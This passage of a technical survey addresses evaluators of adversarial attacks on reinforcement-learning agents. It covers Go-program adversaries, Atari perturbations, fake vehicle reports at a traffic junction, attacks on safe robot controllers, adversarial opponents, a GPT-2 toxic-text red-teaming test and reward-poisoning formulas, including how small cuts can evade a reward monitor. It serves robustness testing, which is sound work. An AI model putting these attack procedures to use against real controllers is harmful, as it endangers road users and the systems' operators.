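| December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New type, which makes KataGo give away stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
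| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence stopped the attack it was built against but failed against an adversary that could train against the defended version. The separately trained adversary in the nine-round test used less than 5% as much computation as the victim. The defences still made attacks harder, since the same adversary won only 4% of games once the victim had 4,096 visits, even after further training.

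These experiments also show that unlimited queries don't guarantee an accurate model of the victim. When the passing adversary predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, as if KataGo didn't search, it won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits. When it simulated KataGo's search, it won 88%. Simulating the search multiplies the attacker's compute by the victim's number of visits, so an evaluator with limited compute may have to use the less accurate model and will then underestimate the threat.

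Without querying the actual victim, the cyclic adversary still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, did much better after learning the strategy from the adversary's games, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The automated transfer results therefore greatly understated what an attacker who understood the weakness could do.

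### Knowledge that arrives too late

Some attackers have the weights but can't use the current observation in time. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) examines this problem on Atari games that run at 60 frames a second, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. An earlier attack by Xiao and colleagues averages gradients over the first states of an episode. On Pong, this took 5 to 7 seconds, during which the game kept running.

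The one-step gradient attack takes only 1 or 2 milliseconds, but it needs the victim's full observation before it can compute the perturbation. That observation consists of the last four frames, and by the time the attacker has all four, three are already in the victim's memory. The attacker would have to rewrite that memory, a capability that most attack descriptions omit.

Tekgul and Marchal avoid both problems by computing one universal perturbation before the episode starts and adding it to everything the victim sees. The attacker copies the victim's network, records one episode, and keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most. Starting from r = 0, the attacker goes through these states. Wherever r doesn't yet change the victim's action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to r, and brings r back within the budget ε. The search stops when

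argmax_a Q(s + r, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

holds for 95% of the recorded states, or after a maximum number of passes. On the DQN policy for Pong this took 36 seconds if each of the four frames could have its own pattern, and 138 seconds if all four had to share one. Adding the result to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds.

The table gives the average return of that policy with ε = 0.01. The last column adds the frame-prediction defence by Lin and colleagues.

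| Attack | No defence | Frame-prediction defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| One-step gradient, computed during play | −21 | 21 |
| Precomputed, one pattern for each of the four frames | −21 | 0.7 |
| Precomputed, the same pattern for every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| Precomputed from averaged gradients | −21 | −21 |

Without the defence, late knowledge barely reduced the damage an attacker could do. With it, the precomputed attacks did far more damage than the attack that used each current observation. An evaluator who ran only the one-step attack would have concluded that the defence worked perfectly. A constant pattern may also corrupt the earlier frames used for the prediction, so that the prediction matches the tampered frame. None of these attacks was designed to get past the defence, and a white-box attacker could have used the precomputed patterns too.

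Tekgul and Marchal call their attacker white-box because it has the network. Demontis and colleagues would use "gray-box" for an attacker who learns everything a few seconds late. Two entries in the record resolve this ambiguity: "weights, before the episode" and "observations, one earlier episode, nothing at the current step". The precomputed attack also benefits from the similarity between episodes of Atari games. City traffic varies more, so one recorded drive might not be enough.

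An evaluator can also test a particular delay directly by computing each perturbation from an observation that is the same number of steps old.

### An attacker who sees one road

An attacker may also see only part of each observation. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real junction in Cologne, where a PPO controller chooses one of eight signal phases every 10 seconds. The controller relies on reports sent by vehicles for its observation, which has 16 numbers, the queue length and the first car's waiting time in each of eight lanes.

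The attacker sits on one of the junction's four roads. It sees the four numbers for that road and the phase the controller chooses. It trains a surrogate on two episodes of normal traffic to predict the phase. It can then report nonexistent cars on its own two lanes, up to a fixed number per lane, but it can't hide real cars or alter reports from the other roads.

The surrogate predicted the phase correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate that saw all 16 numbers, but attacks based on the two surrogates were almost equally harmful. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds, which Saleh and colleagues use instead of the return.

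| Attacker | 10 fake cars per lane | 20 fake cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of fake cars | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate that sees one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate that sees the whole junction | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum, no surrogate | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The poorer surrogate was good enough because the attacker can only add cars, and adding as many as possible is a strong attack that requires no knowledge of the controller (last row). Knowledge still helped the attacker choose whom to delay. With 10 fake cars per lane, the surrogate attack shortened the average wait on the attacker's own road from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

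In a separate test with 10 fake cars per lane, the one-road surrogate caused an average wait of 16.4 seconds. A white-box attacker with the controller's gradients and the same limits caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, and a white-box attacker who could alter every number in either direction caused one of 56.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues place all of these on one "knowledge ladder", but the jump to 56.4 comes from extra capability. Knowledge of the weights alone added 0.6 seconds, which is within the noise. The white-box attack chose each report separately, so one that planned ahead might have done better.

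The result also depends on the victim's seed. Across five new controllers trained with the same settings, the one-road attack with 10 fake cars raised the average wait to 11.9 seconds (range 10.0 to 13.3), so the controller in the table was unusually easy to attack. The learned controller still had a shorter average wait under every attack in the table than a fixed-timing signal had without any attack (38.9 seconds).

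The label "black-box" partly fits. The attacker has no weights, gradients or rewards, and traffic lights are publicly visible. However, the attacker knows the signal phase of the whole junction at every step, and a driver on one road can't always see that. It also knows which quantities the controller uses and how the controller scales them. In the later scheme by Demontis and colleagues, the type of observation is an internal detail of the model, so this attacker would be gray-box. If the reporting format is a public standard, most evaluators would accept "black-box". In either case, the record should list the attacker's access as "4 of 16 observation values, every phase, two episodes".

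### When a poor surrogate makes the victim look safe

If a surrogate attack does little damage to the victim, the victim may be robust, or the attack may have been ineffective. The evaluator can start by running the attack on the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate and the victim both score 100 without attack, and the victim scores 95 under attack. If the surrogate also scores 95, the attack was too weak to test the victim's robustness. If the surrogate scores 10, the attack worked on the surrogate but did not transfer, and the evaluator should try other surrogates before drawing a conclusion about the victim.

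One attack in the traffic study fails the first check. Saleh and colleagues perturbed the report only when the surrogate rated the decision as critical. This happened on about 4% of steps, so the average wait stayed at 5.3 seconds even with 20 fake cars per lane. Someone who had run only this attack would have judged the controller immune, although an attacker with no surrogate could raise the wait to 28.4 seconds.

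A surrogate that differs from the victim can produce stronger attacks than one that resembles it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with others trained by supervised learning. Perturbed images built on the reinforcement-learning models left every target with an accuracy above 40%, while images built on supervised models cut the accuracy of a plain reinforcement-learning model to 8.29%. Reinforcement learning had made the gradients less useful for finding the model's weaknesses but had not removed those weaknesses. An evaluator who attacked only through the most similar model, or only through the victim's own gradients, would have overestimated the victim's robustness. These victims were classifiers, but the lesson applies to choosing surrogates in general.

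An old attack can mislead in the same way as a poor surrogate. The original cyclic adversary never beat a version of KataGo whose training included cyclic positions. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, it won 92% of games. A gray-box test of a new version should therefore train new surrogates or adversaries, with at least as much effort as a real attacker could put in, and report that effort.

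## Testing with only outside observation

A black-box attacker can only observe the victim's behaviour, either by recording it from a distance or by interacting with the victim to provoke a response. For example, someone who wants to attack a self-driving car could film it for a month, or pull out in front of it and see how it reacts.

A tester with recordings of the victim trains a model to predict the victim's actions and uses it to design false observations. A tester who takes part in the environment trains a second agent, such as another car, whose ordinary actions make the victim fail. The first attacker must still be able to alter the victim's observations, while the second only needs to act in the same environment. An evaluator should report the two results separately because the attacks require different capabilities.

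The baseline for false observations is again random noise of the same size. For a second agent, it is one that acts at random.

### Predicting the victim from recordings

Zhao and colleagues give their attacker recordings of 500 episodes in which the trained agent plays without learning or exploring. The attacker doesn't know the agent's network, training algorithm or hyperparameters. It also has no access to the training environment, so it can't train a surrogate agent on the same task.

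The attacker uses these to train a sequence-to-sequence network that predicts the victim's next action, or its next ten, from its recent actions and its recent and current observations. The best length of history depends on the game, so Zhao and colleagues tried every length up to 50 steps, giving each 1% of the full training, and kept the most accurate. For victims trained with DQN, the network predicted the next action correctly 97% of the time in Pong, 93% in a pole-balancing task and 86% in Space Invaders. For the next ten actions, accuracy was 97%, 83% and 82%.

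The attack used gradients computed through the predictor to perturb only the current observation, since the earlier ones were already in the victim's memory. In the pole-balancing task, these perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size did. They did not lower the return significantly more than noise did in any of the three games.

The predictor had learned only from a victim that was playing well, so it has no examples of the unfamiliar situations an attack can create. Zhao and colleagues saw their attacks weaken as an episode went on. An accuracy of 97% on recorded games may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy during an attack, and an evaluator should measure it again on attacked episodes.

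Predicting the victim's actions was more useful for timing its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, leaving time to get clear. The attacker perturbs one observation to change the victim's action several steps later, without altering any observation in between. A predictor trained on a DQN agent worked against agents trained with two other algorithms, though its success rate varied with the game and the algorithm. This attack often lowers the total score only slightly, so a test that measures only the drop in score could miss it.

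The budget for these delayed attacks was ε = 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size might change many actions by itself, so the comparison with noise matters here too.

### Attacks learned from safe demonstrations

Recordings can also reveal what a victim avoids. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps spent speeding, below a limit. Researchers share recordings of safe behaviour so that other agents can learn from them. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, use such recordings to attack. The procedure is:

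1. Collect 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, with each observation, the action that followed and the next observation.
2. Train a network f on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
3. Let an agent of the attacker's own practise for 6,000 steps in a matching environment. Train a scoring network ĉ to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from this agent. Then train the agent to earn the task reward while avoiding high scores. Do all of this twice, and keep the agent as the surrogate π̂.
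4. At each step of the attack, use 25 small gradient steps to search for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

ĉ( f( o_t, π̂(o_t + δ) ) )

5. Add δ to the victim's observation.

The score ĉ is high for situations the safe demonstrator avoided. The perturbation changes only what the victim perceives, so the surrogate acts on the false observation o_t + δ, while f predicts what follows from the true observation o_t. The attacker never queries the victim or learns the real safety rules.

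Fan and colleagues tested the attack on two car tasks, two drone tasks, and a simulated road called MetaDrive. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, roughly the number of steps with a violation. Episodes last up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Task | What counts as a violation | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 (ε = 0.05) | 124.80 (ε = 0.20) |
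| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 (ε = 0.05) | 256.62 (ε = 0.20) |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 (ε = 0.01) | 54.82 (ε = 0.05) |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 (ε = 0.05) | 256.14 (ε = 0.20) |
| MetaDrive | Driving faster than 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 (ε = 0.003) | 11.93 (ε = 0.007) |

The attack caused a higher cost than random perturbations in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered three budgets for each task. In 7 of those 12, it also caused a higher cost than two attacks that use the victim's own critics, the networks that estimate its future reward and safety cost, so the critic-based attacks had not found the worst case. Random perturbations caused a higher cost in the remaining 3 of the 15 comparisons, on CarRun with the smallest budget and DroneRun with the two smaller ones.

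An attacker can also use recordings of a policy other than the victim. Fan and colleagues took 11 pairs of separately trained safe policies and attacked one policy in each pair with recordings of the other. Across three budgets, the resulting cost was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. On CarRun, the attack failed with the victims' own recordings, which contain almost no violations, but recordings of the paired policy raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another. A developer gains little by keeping its recordings secret if someone else has published recordings of safe behaviour for the same task. The study did not test recordings from a different task or from an environment with different dynamics.

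Much of this harm would not have been visible from the return alone. On MetaDrive, the strongest attack lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7 but raised the cost from 0.01 to 11.93. On DroneRun, the return even increased with the attacker's budget. Total cost can also understate the harm, because a drone that crashes early has fewer steps in which to break a rule. On DroneCircle, 94% of episodes ended early at ε = 0.20, compared with 4% at ε = 0.01, and total cost fell at the larger budgets even though the cost per step kept rising. An evaluator of a safe controller should therefore report the return, the cost per step and the share of episodes that end early.

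Testing with noise alone would also have made some defences look stronger than they were. On CarCircle with ε = 0.10, the undefended victim had a cost of 48 under random perturbations, while three victims trained with attacks or noise had costs between 0.1 and 15. Under the demonstration-based attack, the undefended victim's cost was 96.8, and the other three had costs of 65 to 72.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot as it drove around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 5 runs with random noise or the 20 runs without an attack. This attacker needs more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because it reads and alters the output of the robot's image encoder and so must already have broken into the perception software. In both the simulated and the physical tests, the attacker also trains its surrogate on the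 task reward. The knowledge record should list both the encoder access and the task reward.

### Training an opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents that make a victim fail without touching its sensors.

They model the situation as a game between an adversary α and a victim v. If the victim's policy π_v is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment, as an attacker who falsifies observations can. When the adversary takes action a_α in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

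T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v)

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions a_v and T describes the physics of the game. The adversary doesn't know π_v, but it can play against the victim as often as it likes and learn from the results with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it.

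Gleave and colleagues attacked published policies for four contests between simulated robots. These victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. For each victim, the researchers used PPO to train five adversaries from different random seeds, each for 20 million steps. An adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. The researchers kept the best of the five and tested it over 1,000 games.

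In a game called You Shall Not Pass, the victim has to run past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the victim fell over without being touched.

Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, which suggests that the victim didn't lose simply because it had never seen an opponent on the ground. Gleave and colleagues then "masked" the victim by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed value.

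| Blocker | Wins against the normal victim | Wins against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Hiding a normal blocker from the victim made the victim play worse, but hiding the adversary made the victim nearly unbeatable, so the adversary must have been winning by influencing what the victim saw. Evaluators can also hide an opponent from the victim to tell whether the opponent has found a flaw in the victim's policy or is just good at the game.

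The method was less successful in other contests. In sumo between humanoid robots, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents. The adversary did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where its body makes up only 15 numbers in the victim's observation, compared with 24 for the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they see.

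Training the You Shall Not Pass victim against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved victim, won at least as often as the first had. It lay flat on the ground and tripped the victim. The same cycle of defence and renewed attack appeared later in experiments with Go programs.

### When the attacker can't see the victim's reward

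In a competitive game, the attacker can see who won. When the victim has no opponent, the attacker in Zheng and colleagues' work learns only whether the victim completed its task. This signal may arrive only once an episode, so an adversary that explores by making small random changes to its behaviour may never find anything that makes the victim fail.

They therefore add a bonus for exploration, with a weight τ. The bonus comes in four versions, which reward the adversary for

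- visiting states as evenly as possible (state coverage)
- reaching states that none of its earlier policies reached (policy coverage)
- luring the victim towards a chosen bad state, by default its starting position (risk)
- behaving differently from its earlier policies (divergence)

An adversary could end up exploring for its own sake, so an optional correction reduces τ whenever the attack becomes less successful.

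Zheng and colleagues compared this method with the learned adversary from the white-box tests, giving both the same success signal. On one walking task, the victim scored 0.95 without attack and 0.85 under the learned adversary. An adversary with the risk bonus reduced the score to −0.04 after 0.5 million of the 5 million steps allowed. On a running task where the victim scored 0.98 without attack, the risk bonus had no effect, while the policy coverage bonus reduced the score to 0.04. The choice of bonus can therefore change the result greatly even when attackers have the same knowledge, capability and number of steps, so an evaluator should try more than one.

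In contests, the policy coverage bonus with the correction raised the adversary's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 47.02% to 56.96% in a football penalty shootout. The lower figures come from Zheng and colleagues' run of the earlier method. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for the earlier method in You Shall Not Pass, slightly more than the improved method's rate. They had kept the best of five adversaries. Differences in selection or training settings may explain the gap, which is a good reason to rerun an old attack before crediting a new one with an improvement.

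Instead of an opponent, an attacker might control bystanders that have no part in the victim's task, such as other cars on the same motorway. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train such bystanders in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During an episode, their attacker sees only what is near its own agents. At the end, it learns whether the victims succeeded and what condition they are in.

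The attacker can't see the victims' reward, so it builds its own from the ways in which they might fail. Peng and colleagues use damage to the victims and delay to their task, with weights that they set by hand. Since the attacker can only calculate this reward at the end of an episode, it trains a second network M to spread the total over the steps. The network has to minimise

( R_total − Σ M(o_t) )²

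where o_t is what the attacker's agents observed at step t and the sum runs over the episode. The adversaries then learn from the estimates M(o_t), which tell them much sooner which actions helped. On one StarCraft II map, training with this network took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for a traditional reward.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the victims completed their task.

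| Scenario | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars and three neutral cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car and three neutral cars | 72% | 28% |

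These figures don't separate clever behaviour from mere obstruction. Three extra cars at an intersection might delay the victim whatever they did, so an evaluator should also run the test with agents that act at random.

Defences against the neutral agents either made the victims perform worse without an attack or became less effective after the attacker adapted. Retraining a team of victims raised its success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but reduced its success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. On the one-against-one map, a defence called PATROL kept the victim's success rate at 82%, but the rate fell to 38% after the attacker changed the number of neutral agents and retrained them.

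### What inside knowledge is worth

All of these adversaries learn by trial and error. An adversary that could also see inside the victim should learn faster. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much faster by varying only what the adversary could see and keeping its capability, training algorithm and number of steps the same.

The setting was a simulated football match in which each agent controls a team of 11. An agent sees the positions of both teams, the ball and the active player, and chooses among 19 actions. It receives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for each tenth of the field it advances the ball.

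Casper and colleagues first trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. In the first half of training, the victims played against a scripted opponent and received a bonus for varied behaviour. In the second half, they played against another trained agent and received a penalty for unpredictable behaviour, because this made the adversaries' results more consistent.

Four kinds of adversary then trained against every victim, also for 50 million steps with PPO. The p-value is the probability that an adversary would outperform the black-box adversary by at least the measured margin if its extra information were useless.

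| Adversary | What it sees of the victim at each step, besides the game | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing | Baseline |
| Action and value | The probability of each action and the victim's estimate of its future return | 0.00638 |
| Latent | The activations of the network's last layer, from which the victim computes both | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The action probabilities help the adversary predict the victim's next action. The value estimate helps the adversary learn its own value function, which in a competitive game is approximately the negative of the victim's. The activations show how the victim represents the game.

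All three white-box adversaries learned faster than the black-box one and finished with better results. After 5 million training steps, the two that had access to the activations performed about as well as the black-box adversary eventually did after 50 million.

This factor comes from one game and one training algorithm. It may also understate what an attacker with full knowledge could do, because these adversaries only read the victim's internal values as extra inputs. They didn't use the weights to compute gradients or to simulate the victim's replies several moves ahead. The advantage also depends on the adversary receiving these values in the same step in which it has to act. An attacker who obtained them a second later might gain much less.

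The benefit was smaller in the same paper's test on GPT-2, an early language model. Nine white-box and nine black-box adversaries learned to make the model produce toxic text by altering its internal activations. The white-box adversaries did better after 90,000 steps (p = 0.00193), but the two groups performed similarly by 150,000 steps. The "black-box" adversaries couldn't read the activations but could change them, which no outsider could do. The test therefore measures the benefit of reading activations and provides little evidence about real black-box attackers.

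It is unclear whether white-box adversaries also make better training partners. Casper and colleagues found no clear benefit for a simulated running robot. In a workshop version of the study, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman report that agents trained against white-box adversaries coped better with changes in mass and friction. They trained 40 agents of each type and kept the 20 that performed best.

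A second measurement, based on false observations, comes from the robot on the indoor track. Fan and colleagues ran the same attacks with the victim's gradients and with the surrogate's. They measured the share of steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track.

| Attack | With the victim's gradients | With the surrogate's gradients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
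| Demonstration-based | 81.9% | 65.2% | 0.24 |
| Largest change in the victim's action | 83.9% | 34.7% | 0.005 |

The two attacks were about equally harmful when they used the victim's gradients. Without the gradients, the first attack lost a fifth of its effect, which could be due to chance, and the second lost more than half. An attacker who has worked out what the victim must avoid seems to depend less on the victim's weights, so the measured benefit of inside knowledge applies only to the attack tested.

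### Interaction budgets

The black-box football adversary had 50 million steps of practice, and unlimited practice would make it stronger. The victim's weights affect T_α only through π_v(a_v | s), the probability of each action in each state, so an observer with enough time can learn what matters about them by counting how often the victim takes each action. After n visits to a state, the estimate of a probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If a car brakes half the time in some state, 100 visits give its braking probability to within about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 visits to within half a point.

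A black-box attacker that visits every state often enough can learn the same decision problem that a white-box attacker would compute from the weights, and can find an equally damaging solution. White-box access then saves time but doesn't increase the maximum damage. This holds only if the victim doesn't change and the attacker sees everything the victim's choice depends on. A victim with a memory may act differently in two situations that look identical. An attacker who can read the memory will know which action to expect, but a black-box attacker has to infer it from what happened earlier.

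Few real attackers have nearly unlimited practice. A driving controller that acts 20 times a second needs 11.6 days of continuous driving to produce 20 million steps. An attacker following one car around a city could hardly collect that much, but running the controller in a simulator allows many copies at once. The table shows how much the amount of practice varies across published black-box tests.

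| Study | Recordings of the victim or a similar policy | Practice without the victim | Practice against the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 episodes | None | None |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 episodes | 12,000 steps | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, tasks with a success signal | None | None | Up to 5 million steps |
| Gleave and colleagues | None | None | 20 million steps for each adversary |
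| Casper and colleagues, football | None | None | 50 million steps for each adversary |
| Peng and colleagues, one StarCraft II map | None | None | 2 million episodes |

A report on a black-box test should state all three amounts, what the attacker saw at each step, and the computing power it used. It should also count failed attempts. Gleave and colleagues note that an adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim. But they trained five adversaries and kept the best, which took 100 million steps in total, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training, not counting the search for good training settings. Training one adversary took about 8 hours on four processor cores, so training all five would take about 40 hours, which almost any attacker could manage.

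The most useful result is a curve that shows how much return the policy loses after different amounts of attacker practice. Suppose a driving policy has a return of 200 and loses 5 after the attacker has practised for 10,000 steps, 60 after a million and 140 after 50 million. If the policy runs on the developer's servers and each customer can make only 10,000 requests, the relevant loss is 5, provided that attackers can't open many accounts. If customers can run the policy at home, the relevant loss is 140 or more, and the evaluator should extend the test if the curve is still rising at 50 million steps.

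## Testing attacks on the training process

The victim's final weights don't exist yet during training, so the relevant attacker knowledge covers how the environment responds to actions, what rewards it gives, which algorithm the learner uses, and the algorithm's current state, such as its Q-values or stored experience.

Most attackers in this research choose a target policy, written π†, and try to make the learner adopt it. Such an attack may barely reduce the return, so researchers instead report how often the learner follows π† and how large the attacker's changes were.

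Other attackers only want to make the agent learn badly. Demontis and colleagues describe one who knows nothing about the learned policy and occasionally flips the sign of the reward in a chosen state. Agents that explored less were more resilient to this attack. Loss of performance is still the right measure here. The evaluator should run the poisoned policies in the clean environment and compare them with policies trained without an attack, using several seeds for both.

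### Reward poisoning with full knowledge

A white-box reward attacker knows the true rewards R and the transition probabilities. The task is to change the rewards as little as possible while making π† the best policy by a clear margin. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*:

minimise max |Δ(s, a)| over all states and actions

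subject to

- π† beats every other policy by at least ε when the rewards are R − Δ
- Δ(s, π†(s)) = 0 in every state s

Δ(s, a) is the amount the attacker subtracts from the reward for action a in state s, and ε is the margin, measured here as reward per step. The second condition leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters a reward only when the learner takes a different action, which a competent learner does less and less often.

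The problem has an exact solution for every action other than the target:

Δ*(s, a) = max( 0, Q^π†(s, a) − V^π†(s) + ε / μ(s, a) )

The difference Q − V is what the learner would gain by taking action a once and following π† afterwards. The attacker has to cancel that gain and add the margin. μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the learner spends in state s if it takes a there and follows π† everywhere else. Rarely visited states need larger reward cuts, because a small difference there hardly affects the learner's total reward.

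With one state and two actions, the calculation is short. Suppose a delivery car chooses between a motorway, which earns 0.7, and a back road, which earns 0.4. The attacker wants it to take the back road and picks a margin of 0.1. There is only one state, so μ = 1, and the future is the same whichever road the car takes, so Q − V is just the difference in reward:

Δ*(motorway) = 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4

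The learner now receives 0.3 for the motorway and the true 0.4 for the back road.

The total change to the rewards depends on how fast the car learns. A learner's regret is the reward it loses by not having chosen the best action from the start. Suppose the car's regret after T trips is at most √T, or 100 after 10,000 trips. Under the false rewards, each motorway trip adds 0.1 to the regret, so the car takes the motorway at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 times. The attacker changes the reward by 0.4 on each of those trips, for a total of at most 400. Raising the back road's reward by 0.4 instead would create the same margin, but the attacker would have to change the reward on at least 9,000 trips, for a total of at least 3,600.

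A larger margin makes each change bigger but reduces the total:

| Margin ε | Cut to the motorway's reward | Reward the learner receives for it | Most motorway trips in 10,000 | Most total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 250 | 175 |

If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't change any single reward by more than the last row shows. A report should give both the largest single change and the total change, because a monitor that looks for odd individual rewards may catch the attack in the last row but miss the one in the first.

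Rakhsha and colleagues use a single measure that sums the size of each reward change, |r − r′|, adds a penalty λ for each step off the target policy, and divides the total by the number of steps. With λ = 1, the measure for the first row is at most (400 + 1,000)/10,000 = 0.14 per step.

This attack needs no information about the learning algorithm except that the algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero. Knowing more about the learner can still make an attack faster. The same paper describes an earlier attack on Q-learning that sets false rewards based on the learner's current table of Q-values. Such an attack can impose the target policy exponentially faster than one that bases false rewards only on the state and action.

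### The price of not knowing the environment

An attacker who doesn't know the rewards or transitions can't calculate Δ*. In U2, a black-box attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker therefore explores before attacking. The attack targets learners that train on the same task one after another, such as the autopilots of a fleet of cars.

In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the learner's action. This makes all actions equally good, so a learner that can reliably detect small differences between them has to try each one many times before ruling any out. The attacker records the true rewards and transitions during these trials, so it collects more data from a better learner.

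After each learner, the attacker works out which environments still fit the data. The attack phase begins once that set is small enough. The attacker makes every cut large enough to work in all the remaining environments, using the highest plausible Q, the lowest plausible V and the lowest plausible μ. Suppose the attacker of the delivery car has narrowed the motorway's reward to between 0.65 and 0.75 and the back road's to between 0.35 and 0.45. The safe cut is 0.75 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is 0.1 more than the white-box attacker needs. Four times as much data would halve the width of both ranges and reduce the excess to 0.05.

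The guarantee shows what the missing knowledge costs. If the attack covers L learners and the first k of them serve for exploration, then with high probability the average cost per step is at most

(k / L) · C + (max Δ* + λ + m) · N / T

C is a limit on the cost of an exploration step, m is the excess the attacker will accept, and N is the largest number of its T steps that a learner spends off the target policy. The corresponding limit for the white-box attack is (max Δ* + λ) · N / T. For the delivery car, with m = 0.1, the second term is 0.15 instead of 0.14.

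The first term covers exploration, which the attacker does only once. If exploration takes 20 learners, it contributes half of C when the attacker has 40 learners and a hundredth of C when there are 2,000. The number needed for exploration grows only with the logarithm of L, so for a large enough fleet the black-box attack takes little more effort than the white-box one. An attacker who gets a single training run can't spread exploration over many learners in this way.

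The cost formula leaves out the chance that the attacker is caught. Learners trained on coin flips will perform badly, and a developer who tests the first few cars would probably notice. The guarantee also requires that the number of states be finite and that the learner visit all of them under any policy. The amount of data it requires can grow about 10,000-fold when the discount factor γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

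Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a black-box attack that works within one training run. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy while estimating how the environment behaves, then switches to fixed penalties for actions that depart from that policy. If the first stage takes about √T of the T episodes, the total amount of tampering grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this comes to about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a white-box attack on a learner whose regret grows as √T.

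This guarantee applies to one class of learners, and only if both stages pass certain checks. When a check fails, the procedure returns "non-attackable", which means only that this attack couldn't be certified with the available data. An evaluator should not record that result as evidence that the system is robust.

### When full knowledge is not enough

Some environments resist reward poisoning even by a white-box attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found an exact test for this resistance in linear environments, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The test searches for false rewards that make the target action best by a margin in every state that the target policy π† visits, while leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged. If the largest possible margin is positive, an attacker can impose π† with total tampering that grows more slowly than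 the length of training. If it is zero or negative, every successful attack on some standard learners requires total tampering that grows in proportion to the length of training.

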